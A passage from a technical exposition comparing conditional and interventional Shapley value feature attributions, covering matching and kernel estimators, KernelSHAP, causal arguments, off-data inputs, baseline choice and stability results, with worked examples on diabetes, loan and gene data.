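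Sundararajan and Najmi also use the table to argue that conditional values are not linear in the model. The credit for y is 22.5 when the model is y² and y is the only feature, and the credit for x is 4 when the model is x and x is the only feature. But when both features are included, each gets 13.25 for the sum of the two models. The discrepancy comes from changing the set of features between explanations. If both features are included throughout, each gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25. The problem can still arise in practice, for example if an analyst explains each tree of an ensemble using only the features in that tree. Sundararajan and Najmi found large failures of linearity on medical data with just two trees of depth two.

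### The diabetes study

Those data cover 442 diabetes patients, with ten features (age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements) and a measure of how far the disease had progressed a year later. Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets the coefficients of less useful features to zero. Three features had nonzero coefficients: body mass index (399), blood pressure (4.9) and the fifth blood measurement (291). The other seven had no effect on the model's predictions.

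The experiment covered predictions for 20 patients. Baseline Shapley values were zero for the seven features the model did not use, but the exact-matching estimate gave them credit. Some of that credit may be legitimate under the conditional rule, because blood measurements can be informative about one another. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data shows the effect of sparsity more clearly. In the original file, patients share some values, such as their sex, and the attributions differ between features. With the noise, every value is unique and all ten features get identical attributions. Such noise hardly changes the model's predictions or the true conditional expectations, so the change comes from the estimator.

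The obvious fix is to accept near matches. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting two patients as matching on a feature if their values were within 0.1 standard deviations, and then within 0.2. This made the estimate less sensitive to noise, but the two thresholds gave different attributions, and they found no clear way to decide how close a match should be.

A rough calculation shows why neither width solves the problem. Suppose the features were independent and normally distributed and the explicand were average on all of them. The number of other patients who match, out of 442, would then be about:

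| Known features | Within 0.1 SD | Within 0.2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 70 |
| 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 |

Correlated features would leave more matches and unusual patients fewer. For most coalitions of ten features, the explicand would again be almost alone.

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, defend near matching and ask the user to define similarity for each feature. They argue that an average over a very small group, though it may be poorly determined, is much better determined than a prediction for an extreme or impossible input. Their example is a house-price model for 506 areas around Boston. For one area, the crime rate was the most important feature under baseline Shapley values, with the average area as the reference input, but one of the least important under near matching. Mase and colleagues attribute the difference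 to an unreliable prediction for a hybrid input unlike any area in the data.

Dividing each feature into a few groups has a similar effect and makes the comparison group easy to describe. Mase and colleagues cite studies of related problems that find diminishing returns beyond five to ten groups per feature. But even with five equal groups per feature, only about three of 10,000 rows would match on a coalition of five independent features.

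### Kernel weights and the choice of bandwidth

Near matching with a cut-off counts a row fully or not at all. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed the smooth similarity weights that the *shapr* package uses:

$$\hat v_h(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_S, x^i_{\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2h^2}\right), \qquad D_i^2 = \frac{(x_S - x^i_S)^{\top}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - x^i_S)}{|S|}.$$

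For a single feature, the distance D is the difference between the two values, measured in standard deviations. For several features, the inverse covariance matrix corrects for correlations between them, and dividing by |S| keeps distances comparable between small and large coalitions. The bandwidth h determines how quickly the weights fall as distance increases. At h = 0.1, one of the settings Aas and colleagues tested, a row at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.61, and a row at distance 0.3 has 0.01.

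Up to a constant, the sum of the weights is a kernel density estimate of p(x_S), which is the average height at x_S of the Gaussian bumps on the rows. The weight w_i is the height of row i's bump multiplied by a constant c, so

$$\hat p(x_S) = \frac{1}{n\,c}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i, \qquad c = (2\pi h^2 |S|)^{|S|/2}\sqrt{\det \Sigma_{SS}}.$$

The constant depends on the coalition and the bandwidth but not on the row. Multiplying the numerator by the same factor, 1/(nc), gives an estimate of the integral over the joint density, and the factor cancels in the ratio. Aas and colleagues note that their method is equivalent to the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard regression technique, when it uses all the rows. The lecture notes *Kernel regression estimation* derive that estimator by replacing both densities with kernel estimates in the same ratio of integrals that defines the conditional value.

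The marginal density also appears in the formulas for the estimator's error. For one known feature, Androma's *Pointwise Bias and Variance Expansion for the Nadaraya-Watson Estimator* gives

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{h^2\mu_2}{2}\left(m'' + \frac{2m'p'}{p}\right), \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{R\,s^2}{n\,h\,p}.$$

Here m is the true conditional mean given the known feature, p is that feature's density, s² is the variance of the output around m, and μ₂ and R are constants that depend on the shape of the kernel. Halving the bandwidth cuts the bias to a quarter but doubles the variance. The variance also rises tenfold where the density is a tenth as high. With several known features, the variance grows like 1/h^|S|, so halving the bandwidth for a coalition of five features multiplies the variance by 32.

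As the bandwidth h approaches 0, all the weight goes to the nearest row. If that row is the explicand, the features again receive equal attributions. As h grows without limit, all weights become equal and the estimate becomes the interventional value. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), who compared ways of estimating conditional Shapley values, point out that accepting less similar rows breaks the dependence between features that the conditional rule is meant to preserve. In the matching method, by contrast, a very wide cut-off makes every coalition's average equal to the overall average, so all attributions become zero.

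Exact and near matching use each row's own prediction, while Aas and colleagues insert the explicand's values for S into the row and run the model again. Inserting these values keeps v(N) equal to f(x), but it can create combinations that are not in the data, and it requires new model runs for each coalition. Aas and colleagues limited these runs to 1,000 per coalition in their experiments.

They choose the bandwidth with a version of the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the flexibility of the estimate. Doing this separately for every coalition and explicand is slow, so they also tried two alternatives, sharing one bandwidth among coalitions of the same size or fixing it at 0.1 throughout.

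Changing the bandwidth can't make up for a lack of nearby rows. Aas and colleagues found that kernel weighting worked very well with a few known features, but that methods assuming a Gaussian distribution or a Gaussian copula did better with more. A Gaussian copula keeps each feature's observed distribution and uses a Gaussian only for the dependence between features. They therefore tested combining kernel weights for coalitions of up to three features with one of the Gaussian methods for larger ones. With ten features, this combination uses kernel weights for 175 of the 1,022 coalitions that need an estimate, and the other 847 depend on an assumed form for the joint distribution.

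## Filling in features from background rows

Matching and kernel weighting need rows that resemble the explicand, and such rows run out as the coalition grows. The interventional rule can use every row because it replaces the row's values for the known features with the explicand's. KernelSHAP computes interventional Shapley values this way. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most commonly used software packages follow the interventional rule.

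### KernelSHAP step by step

1. Choose the coalitions to evaluate.
2. For each coalition S, copy every background row and replace its values for the features in S with the explicand's.
3. Run the model on each of these spliced rows.
4. Average the outputs to get v(S).
5. Fit a weighted linear regression to the values v(S). Its coefficients are the attributions.

Suppose the explicand earns $90,000, owes $5,000 and has spent 12 years in the current job, and a background row has $30,000, $20,000 and 2 years. For the coalition {income}, the spliced row has an income of $90,000, a debt of $20,000 and 2 years in the job. With 100 background rows, v({income}) is the average score of the 100 spliced rows.

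The regression has one coefficient per feature. It approximates each coalition's value by v(∅) plus the coefficients of the coalition's members:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d} k(S)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr]^2, \qquad k(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The formula for k(S) would give the empty and full coalitions infinite weight. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) instead constrains the coefficients to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

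For the invented loan scores from the beginning, this regression gives the same values as the Shapley formula. With three features, all six partial coalitions have a weight of 1/3. Coefficients of 16 for income, 10 for debt and 4 for years in the job predict a score of 66 for income alone, compared with 62 in the table, and 76 for income and debt, compared with 74. The squared errors over the six coalitions add up to 87, the minimum for coefficients that total 30. Moving one point from income to years in the job, for instance, raises the sum to 91.

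With 20 features there are more than a million coalitions, so KernelSHAP samples them with probabilities proportional to k(S). About 30% of the draws go to the 40 coalitions with only one known or only one unknown feature. *RelShap* (2026), which bases its description of the procedure on the code, reports that a coalition drawn twice counts twice in the regression. If the budget covers every coalition, KernelSHAP uses them all instead of sampling.

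Eleven features have 2,048 coalitions, so 100 background rows require 204,800 model calls for one explicand, while a single baseline requires 2,048. (A program can save about a hundred of the 204,800, because every spliced row for the full coalition is the explicand itself.)

These calls add up when an analyst explains many predictions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained a credit model's predictions for 9,000 borrowers using 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows, or about 920 million spliced inputs. One such computation took roughly 24 hours on a single graphics processor. For decision trees, the interventional TreeSHAP algorithm computes the same values without evaluating each coalition separately.

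### Averaging over rows and averaging over attributions

Interventional Shapley values are the average of baseline Shapley values, with each background row serving once as the baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, give a proof that needs only the definition. Let v_k(S) be the model's output when background row k supplies the out-of-coalition features, and let c_S be the weight of coalition S in the Shapley formula. With K rows, v_int(S) is the average of the v_k(S), so

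$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_i(v_{\text{int}}) &= \sum_{S} c_S\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k(S\cup\{i\})-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k(S)\right]\\
&= \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{S} c_S\bigl[v_k(S\cup\{i\})-v_k(S)\bigr] = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i(v_k).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line only changes the order of two finite sums, which works because every coalition uses the same rows with the same weight, 1/K. Under the conditional rule, the weights change with the coalition, and Merrick and Taly note that the conditional value function does not fit this scheme.

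Before averaging, the attributions for row k add up to f(x) − f(x^k), so they explain why the explicand's score differs from that of the applicant in row k.

Averaging the background rows into a single baseline generally gives different attributions from computing attributions against each row and averaging those. For example, let f = x₁x₂, with explicand (1, 1) and background rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each feature gets 0.5 against the first row and 0 against the second, so the interventional attributions are 0.25 each. Against the averaged row, (0.5, 0.5), each feature gets 0.375. The two procedures agree for linear models. An earlier version of DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, used the averaged input as its baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee replaced this with an average of the attributions over baselines.

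### Why rare values do not increase the sampling error

If the background rows are independent random draws from the data, the attributions φ_i(v_k) are independent too. The variance of an average of K independent numbers is their common variance divided by K, so the standard error is

$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt K},$$

where σ_i is the standard deviation of feature i's attribution across rows. Merrick and Taly use this to put confidence intervals on attributions. If income's attribution varies by 20 points from row to row, 100 rows give a standard error of 2 points, and halving it takes 400 rows.

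The marginal density p(x_S) does not appear in this formula because the procedure writes x_S into every row rather than finding rows that already contain it. The explicand's values can still affect σ_i, because the model may be more sensitive to the unknown features at some values of x_S than at others. But if the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, every single-baseline attribution lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error with 100 rows is at most 0.1, however unusual the explicand is.

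Sampling coalitions adds a separate error. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this error also falls with the square root of the number of samples, here coalitions, which confirms a conjecture from *Improving KernelSHAP*. Adding coalitions does not reduce the error from the background rows, or vice versa.

### When the rules give the same answer

Sundararajan and Najmi prove three results relating the rules. The first is that conditional and interventional values are equal when the features are independent, which also follows from the density ratio being 1 then.

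The second result constructs a distribution for which the conditional rule gives baseline values in the limit. Each feature independently takes the explicand's value with a small probability ε and the baseline's value otherwise. Given the features in S, all the unknown features take their baseline values with probability (1 − ε)^(d−|S|), which is about 0.99 for ten unknown features and ε = 0.001. As ε approaches 0, the conditional value approaches f(x_S, x′), the single-baseline value. The marginal probability of the coalition's values, which is ε^|S| if the explicand and baseline differ on every feature, also approaches 0. Dividing by it causes no trouble because the probabilities are exact and the same factor appears in the numerator.

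Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the difference between baseline values and conditional values computed from data is due to the choice of distribution. But almost everybody in the invented distribution is identical to the baseline, so a baseline value may still be a poor estimate of a conditional value for real applicants.

Drawing each absent feature separately, as QII does, makes all features independent, so it can give different attributions from drawing whole rows. Suppose the model outputs x₁x₂, and the features are both 0 in half the background rows and both 1 in the other half. The average output is 0.5 when whole rows are drawn. It is 0.25 when features are drawn separately, because only a quarter of the inputs are then (1, 1). For the explicand (1, 1), the attributions therefore sum to 0.5 with whole rows and 0.75 with separate draws.

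Merrick and Taly compare several sampling schemes on a model that recommends hiring movers only if they are male and good at lifting. In their data, 50% of applicants are both, 40% are men who are not good lifters, and 10% are neither. For a man who lifts well, the attributions are:

| How the absent features are drawn | Male | Good lifter |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional on the known features | 0.028 | 0.472 |
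| Whole rows, as in KernelSHAP | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Each feature separately, as in QII | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniformly over all possible values | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model treats the two features identically, but only the uniform scheme gives them equal credit. Being male gets little credit in the other rows because 90% of applicants are male, so the background usually supplies that value. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this unequal credit as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues disagree, arguing that a value further from its average should get more credit for an output that is further from its average. Their argument makes sense if the goal is to explain why this applicant scored higher than most, but not if it is to find which conditions the model imposes.

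Readers may prefer the version that shuffles each feature separately. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated it the clearest of the variants they saw, even though it creates more unrealistic inputs than drawing whole rows does.

### The causal argument for ignoring the dependence

Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional average the right target, so in their view, approximating the conditional expectation more closely makes the attributions worse. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers that enter the program. Only those numbers determine the output, so to find how much the income input contributes, they ask what happens to the output when somebody sets that input to a given value.

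Causal inference distinguishes setting a variable from observing it, and writes the former with a "do" operator. Observing a high income changes what one expects about the applicant's debt, so the expected score changes partly because of debt. Setting the income input leaves the distribution of the other inputs alone. For a model with three inputs and output Y,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\mathbb{E}_{(x_2',\,x_3')\,\sim\,p(x_2,\,x_3)}\bigl[f(x_1,\,x_2',\,x_3')\bigr].$$

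The values of the other two inputs come from p(x₂, x₃) rather than from p(x₂, x₃ | x₁). Intervening on the first input breaks its link to the other two but preserves the link between those two, which is why the rule draws whole rows. Applying the same reasoning to any coalition gives the interventional value function. This reasoning assumes only that a program's inputs cause its output, so it doesn't require knowing how income and debt affect each other in the world.

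The paper's experiments add less than its argument does. Janzing and colleagues simulated linear models with 3 and 10 Gaussian features and fitted linear models to smartphone motion data. They took the true attribution to be each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and interventional estimates came closer to it than conditional ones. But for a linear model that formula is the interventional Shapley value, so they had already assumed the answer to the question in dispute.

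The causal argument establishes that leaving out the marginal density is not a shortcut if the aim is to describe how the program responds to its inputs, but it cannot show that everyone who asks for an explanation has that aim. Sarpong and Commey describe the conditional value as the natural measure of how informative a feature is about the prediction.

### The problem of off-data inputs

The main objection to splicing is that it can produce inputs the model was never meant to handle. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. If the explicand is (2, 3, 6) and the third feature is unknown, a background row could supply −0.5, which gives (2, 3, −0.5). No real record can have these values, so training gives no assurance that the model's output there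 is sensible, but that output is still included in the average.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) shows a handwritten digit in which pixels from other digits replace the unknown ones. The resulting images are not recognisable as digits. According to the paper, replacing features this way is justified only if the features are independent.

A model's outputs on unrealistic inputs can also be used to deceive. The paper on problems with Shapley-value-based explanations describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP creates. KernelSHAP's explanations then make the models look fair. Adding background rows would not help, because the estimate would get closer to an average that includes the misleading outputs.

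Blöbaum and Minorics, two of the three researchers who made the causal argument, later accepted part of this objection in a paper led by Taufiq. They still consider intervention the correct way to fix a feature, but they argue that a model is characterised mainly by its behaviour on realistic data. Their method, ManifoldShap, trains a classifier to recognise inputs inside a chosen region, such as the region where the data density is above a threshold, and disregards the model's outputs elsewhere. Averaging over only the accepted inputs means dividing by the share that the classifier accepts, so the denominator can again be small when few splices are realistic.

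How much the objection matters depends on the use. An engineer debugging a program may want to know what it does with strange inputs, especially if such inputs could reach it. A rejected loan applicant has less reason to care how the model would score an impossible combination of features.

### Choosing the baseline or the background

Using a single baseline avoids sampling error, but the attributions can change greatly with the choice of baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained an image classifier's predictions for pictures of black objects, including a plane, a horse and an ostrich. With an all-black image as the baseline, dark pixels received little credit, since replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. The dark pixels received a large share of the credit when the baselines were 1,000 random training images.

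Changing the background can also change what the attributions measure. The same paper explains a model's estimate of the risk that a 74-year-old man will die within fifteen years. When the background is the general population, his age and sex contribute most to the explanation. When it is other men over 60, his sex contributes nothing, his age contributes less, and his physical activity contributes much more. Neither set of attributions is wrong, because they compare him with different groups. Restricting the background to similar people may also produce fewer inputs that fall outside the data distribution, because the filled-in values come from a narrower group.

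Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this flexibility for rejected loan applicants. If the baseline has the applicant's own values for features that nobody can change, such as age, those features get no credit, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could do differently. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and the reader has to know what it was.

Even with a fixed background population, feature rankings can vary with the random sample of rows. Hwang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP five times, with 100 random rows each time, on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features. For one neural network, the top-ranked feature changed at least once for 67.7% of the borrowers in the test set, and it differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. The attributions changed little, but small changes can reorder features with nearly equal attributions. Using 1,600 rows instead of 100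 cut the share of comparisons with a different top three from 49% to 19%. Sixteen times as many rows should cut the numerical error in the attributions to a quarter, so disagreement in the rankings fell proportionally less than that error should have.

A common way to reduce the number of model calls is to summarise the data with cluster centres. In their survey of algorithms, Chen and colleagues recommend clustering when the background is small, because it covers the data better. Hwang and colleagues found that cluster centres made repeated explanations much more consistent but moved them further from those based on all training rows. For a decision tree on the borrower data, the top three features differed from those based on all training rows in 89% of comparisons when the background was cluster centres and in 6% when it was random rows. Cluster centres define a different background distribution,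 so their Shapley values can be consistent and still differ from those for the original data.

### Repeated conditional and interventional estimates on the Diabetes data

Hwang and colleagues also compared the repeatability of the two rules. They used medical records of 392 women of Pima heritage, a different dataset from the 442 patients in Sundararajan and Najmi's study. They trained two models on 313 of the records to predict a diabetes diagnosis from eight features, and explained the predictions for the other 79. One model was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network, and the other was FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. They kept each model fixed and repeated the estimation five times per rule.

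The conditional values came from *ctree*, which fits decision trees to estimate the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. It used all 313 training records and 1,000 random draws. For the interventional values, KernelSHAP used a new random sample of 100 training records in each repetition and a budget of 256 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition of the eight features.

| Model and rule | Patients whose top feature changed | Pairs of repetitions with different top features | Pairs with the same top three |
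|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer, conditional | 10.1% | 5.2% | 85.7% |
| FT-Transformer, interventional | 13.9% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| MLP, conditional | 12.7% | 5.8% | 82.2% |
| MLP, interventional | 16.5% | 9.0% | 80.1% |

The conditional estimates were more repeatable on every measure, but the differences were small. The first column corresponds to 8 versus 11 of the 79 patients for FT-Transformer and 10 versus 13 for the MLP.

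The sampling budgets also favoured the conditional estimates. If the outputs varied equally under both rules, an average of 100 outputs would have about 3.2 times the random error of an average of 1,000. The conditional method also used the same 313 records in every repetition, while the interventional method's background records changed. When Hwang and colleagues gave KernelSHAP all 313 training records as background, the disagreement between repetitions on this dataset fell to about zero. Using all 313 takes about 80,000 model calls per patient instead of 25,600. Hwang and colleagues say that the comparison does not isolate the effect of conditioning.

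The comparison therefore applies only to two procedures at particular settings, and does not show that the conditional rule is inherently more stable. It also does not measure accuracy. If the trees incorrectly model how the eight features depend on one another, much the same error is likely to appear in every repetition because each starts from the same records, so the top feature can stay the same and still be wrong.

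## A linear model with correlated features

Nobody knows the true conditional values for the diabetes records, so Hwang and colleagues could only compare the estimates with one another. Both rules have exact formulas for a linear model whose features follow a Gaussian distribution.

### Two features, one of them unused

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation r. The model is f = x₁, which does not depend on x₂. Given only x₂, the expected value of x₁ is r x₂.

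| Known features | Conditional v(S) | Interventional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | r x₂ | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | x₁ | x₁ |

Averaging the two marginal contributions of each feature gives the conditional attributions:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[x_1 - 0] + \tfrac12\,[x_1 - r x_2] = x_1 - \frac{r x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\,[r x_2 - 0] + \tfrac12\,[x_1 - x_1] = \frac{r x_2}{2}.$$

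The interventional attributions are x₁ for the first feature and 0 for the second. With r = 0.9 and the explicand (1, 1), the conditional attributions are 0.55 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂, which the model does not use. For the explicand (0, 2), the output equals the average, and both interventional attributions are 0. The conditional attributions are −0.9 and 0.9, because knowing x₂ raises the expected output to 1.8 and then also knowing x₁ returns it to 0.

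For a linear model with any number of features and coefficients β, the interventional formula is just as short. When feature i becomes known, x_i replaces its mean μ_i and nothing else changes. The marginal contribution is therefore the same in every coalition, and so

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i).$$

This takes one multiplication per feature. Aas and colleagues prove the same formula for the conditional rule when the features are independent. When they are correlated, the conditional values for two standardised features are

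$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \frac r2(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 - \frac r2(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2).$$

The second term moves credit from one feature to the other, so it cancels in the sum. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulate the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the explicand (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 1, 2.45 and 2.55.

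### How the division becomes a matrix inverse

Dividing one Gaussian density by another means subtracting their exponents. With two features and x₂ known,

$$\frac{p(x_1,x_2)}{p(x_2)} \;\propto\; \exp\!\left[-\frac{x_1^2-2r x_1x_2+x_2^2}{2(1-r^2)}+\frac{x_2^2}{2}\right] = \exp\!\left[-\frac{(x_1-r x_2)^2}{2(1-r^2)}\right].$$

Given x₂, x₁ is Gaussian with mean r x₂ and variance 1 − r², so the analyst needs to estimate only the slope r. At x₂ = 4 the marginal density of x₂ is about 1/3,000 of its peak, yet an error of 0.01 in r changes the conditional mean by only 0.04. The variance doesn't depend on x₂, a convenient property of Gaussians that *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) also uses. The formula assumes that the slope, which is estimated mostly from common values of x₂, also holds for rare ones.

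With several known features, the exponent of p(x_S) contains the inverse of their covariance matrix, which is the source of the inverse in the earlier formula for the conditional mean. Because the model is linear, its expected output is its output at that mean, so no sampling is necessary.

Inverting the covariance matrix can greatly magnify errors when two known features are nearly duplicates. For two standardised features with correlation r, the matrix has eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r. The ratio of the larger eigenvalue to the smaller, called the condition number, limits how much the inversion can magnify a relative error. At r = 0.99, it is 1.99 / 0.01 = 199.

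Suppose an analyst predicts an unknown third feature from these two, and its true covariance with each is 0.5. The correct coefficients are about 0.25 and 0.25. If the analyst estimates the covariances as 0.51 and 0.49, the coefficients become 1.25 and −0.75, so an error of 0.01 in each covariance produces an error of 1 in each coefficient. For most explicands the two coefficient errors nearly cancel, because x₁ and x₂ are almost equal. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the predicted third feature is typically off by about that much. If an explicand's two values differ by 1, the prediction is off by 1. That difference is seven standard deviations, so such a pair has a tiny marginal density, and the problem with small denominators partly remains.

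### Paying the exponential cost once

The conditional mean gives v(S) for one coalition, and there are 2^d coalitions. A naive calculation inverts a matrix for every coalition and repeats the whole process for every explicand. Chen, Janizek and colleagues avoid this repetition by averaging matrices over all feature orderings before seeing any explicand. They can do this because the conditional mean is a linear function of x whose matrices depend only on the covariances.

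*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) simplifies their result to

$$\phi_i = \beta^{\top} D_i\,(x-\mu).$$

For each coalition, one matrix turns the explicand's distance from the mean, x − μ, into the expected distance given the known features. D_i is the average change in that matrix when feature i joins. Each product β^⊤D_i is a row of d numbers, and stacking the rows gives a single d × d matrix. For the model f = x₁ it is

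$$\begin{pmatrix}\phi_1\\ \phi_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -r/2\\ 0 & r/2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\ x_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Computing the matrices D_i takes on the order of d³ × 2^d operations, or about 8 billion for 20 features. After that, each explanation takes 400 multiplications. The matrices don't depend on β, so a bank that refits its linear model on the same features can reuse them. The interventional formula needs 20 multiplications per explanation and no preparation beyond computing the means.

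At 40 features the one-off computation would take around 7 × 10^16 operations, so Chen, Janizek and colleagues approximate the matrices from a random sample of orders. In their simulations, the estimates were immediately exact when the features were independent and converged more slowly as the correlation rose.

For a linear model, the method needs only the conditional means of the unknown features, so its formula is correct for any distribution in which those means are linear in the known features. It fails when the relationship is curved, for example if average debt rises with income up to a point and then falls. Chen, Covert and colleagues warn that the method is biased when the data are not Gaussian, which they say is nearly always, but that warning is a little too broad for a linear model.

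### Mortality, loans and leukaemia genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues tried both rules on real data. They first used a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Their linear model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index received no credit under the interventional rule. Under the conditional rule, it received noticeable credit, and the other features received less than they had under the interventional rule. When they left body mass index out of the list of features to explain, the conditional values were close to the interventional ones. The model was the same both times, so a conditional attribution depends partly on which features the analyst chooses to explain.

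For the second test, Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then set them to their means one at a time, up to ten features, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. This result was nearly guaranteed, because a logistic regression is linear in log odds, and setting feature i to its mean lowers the output by exactly β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is the interventional value. They make the same point when they explain the result. The test shows how much an applicant could lose by following the conditional ranking, which may put a feature the model doesn't use near the top, but it doesn't show that real applicants could change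 one feature without changing the others.

The third test favoured the conditional rule. It used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. For a lasso fitted to these data, ranking the genes by average conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional attribution. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and a dropped gene may be the one that affects the response. The conditional rule assigns some of the credit to the dropped genes.

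They conclude that neither rule is right in general. A rejected applicant wants attributions that are "true to the model", which are the interventional ones, while a biologist, who isn't interested in one particular lasso, wants attributions that are "true to the data".

But they also found that the biologist could identify the causal genes faster by changing the model instead of the rule. An elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the lasso's penalty, spreads its coefficients over correlated genes during training. In this experiment, its interventional values recovered the causal genes about as well as the lasso's conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds on a laptop, while estimating the conditional matrices took six hours.

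The loan case is less settled than their conclusion suggests. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas and colleagues preferred conditional values for managing financial risk, partly because interventional attributions for highly correlated features can be implausibly large.

### Models that agree on the data

Suppose x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ is x₁ plus noise with variance 0.01, as when two databases record the same income. The models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ then make almost the same predictions. Their outputs have a standard deviation of about 2, and even 2x₁ and 2x₂ typically differ by only 0.2. All three models output 2 for the explicand (1, 1).

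| Model | Interventional attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2, 0 | 1.010, 0.990 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1, 1 | 1.005, 0.995 |
| 2x₂ | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) use a family of models like this to show that changing how a model is written can change its interventional values even when its predictions barely change. They work at the lender Discover and worry about models that a company retrains regularly.

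The attributions can also be far larger than anything the model outputs. Let δ be the variance of the noise, and take

$$f = \frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{\delta}}.$$

With δ = 0.01, the model is 10x₁ − 10x₂. The difference between the features has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the output has a standard deviation of 1. The interventional attributions are 10x₁ and −10x₂. For the explicand (1, 0.9), the output is 1, the interventional attributions are 10 and −9, and the conditional attributions are about 0.54 and 0.46.

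As δ shrinks, the output keeps its standard deviation of 1 while the coefficients grow without limit. Miroshnikov and colleagues use smaller noise, with a standard deviation of δ instead of √δ. In their version the output shrinks towards zero as the attributions grow.

### When similar predictions guarantee similar attributions

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under the conditional rule. Take any two models f and g whose outputs have a finite mean square, and draw the explicand X from the data. Then

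$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \phi^{\text{cond}}(f;X)-\phi^{\text{cond}}(g;X)\bigr\rVert^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]}.$$

The left side is the typical distance between the two lists of attributions, and the right side is the typical difference between the two predictions. The bound holds however strongly the features depend on one another, because averaging over unknown features never increases the mean square of a function.

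The guarantee covers exact conditional values, which an analyst rarely has, but not estimates such as averages over matching rows. It also holds only on average over explicands, so differences can be large at individual inputs in low-density regions.

Interventional values have a similar guarantee, but for inputs that combine two random rows. Each input takes the features in a random coalition from one row and the rest from the other, with all 2^d coalitions equally likely. Interventional attributions are continuous with respect to the mean squared difference between models on these inputs. With two features, half of the inputs are real rows and half mix two rows. For 10x₁ − 10x₂, the standard deviation of the output is 1 on real rows and about 14 on mixed rows, so attributions of around 10 are in proportion to how much the output varies on the mixed rows.

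Whether agreement on the data is enough depends on the density ratio. The stability theory uses it upside down, with the product of the marginals over the joint density, so it measures how many times more common a combination is among splices than in the data. There are three cases:

- **Some splices are impossible in the data.** If x₂ always equals x₁ exactly, the models x₁ and x₂ are indistinguishable on real inputs, yet one gives all the credit to the first feature and the other to the second. The data then don't determine the interventional values. They always do if anything with zero probability in the data also has zero probability among splices.
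- **The inverted ratio has an upper limit.** Small differences between models then cause limited differences in attributions. The typical size of an attribution is at most 1 + 2m times that of the output, where m is the largest distance of the inverted ratio from 1. In the original four-cell table the inverted ratio peaks at 0.25 / 0.05 = 5, so the factor is at most 9.
- **The inverted ratio grows too fast.** Take a range A of one feature and a range B of another. If the inverted ratio for the pair, multiplied by the probability of B, has no upper limit, then no factor is large enough for all models.

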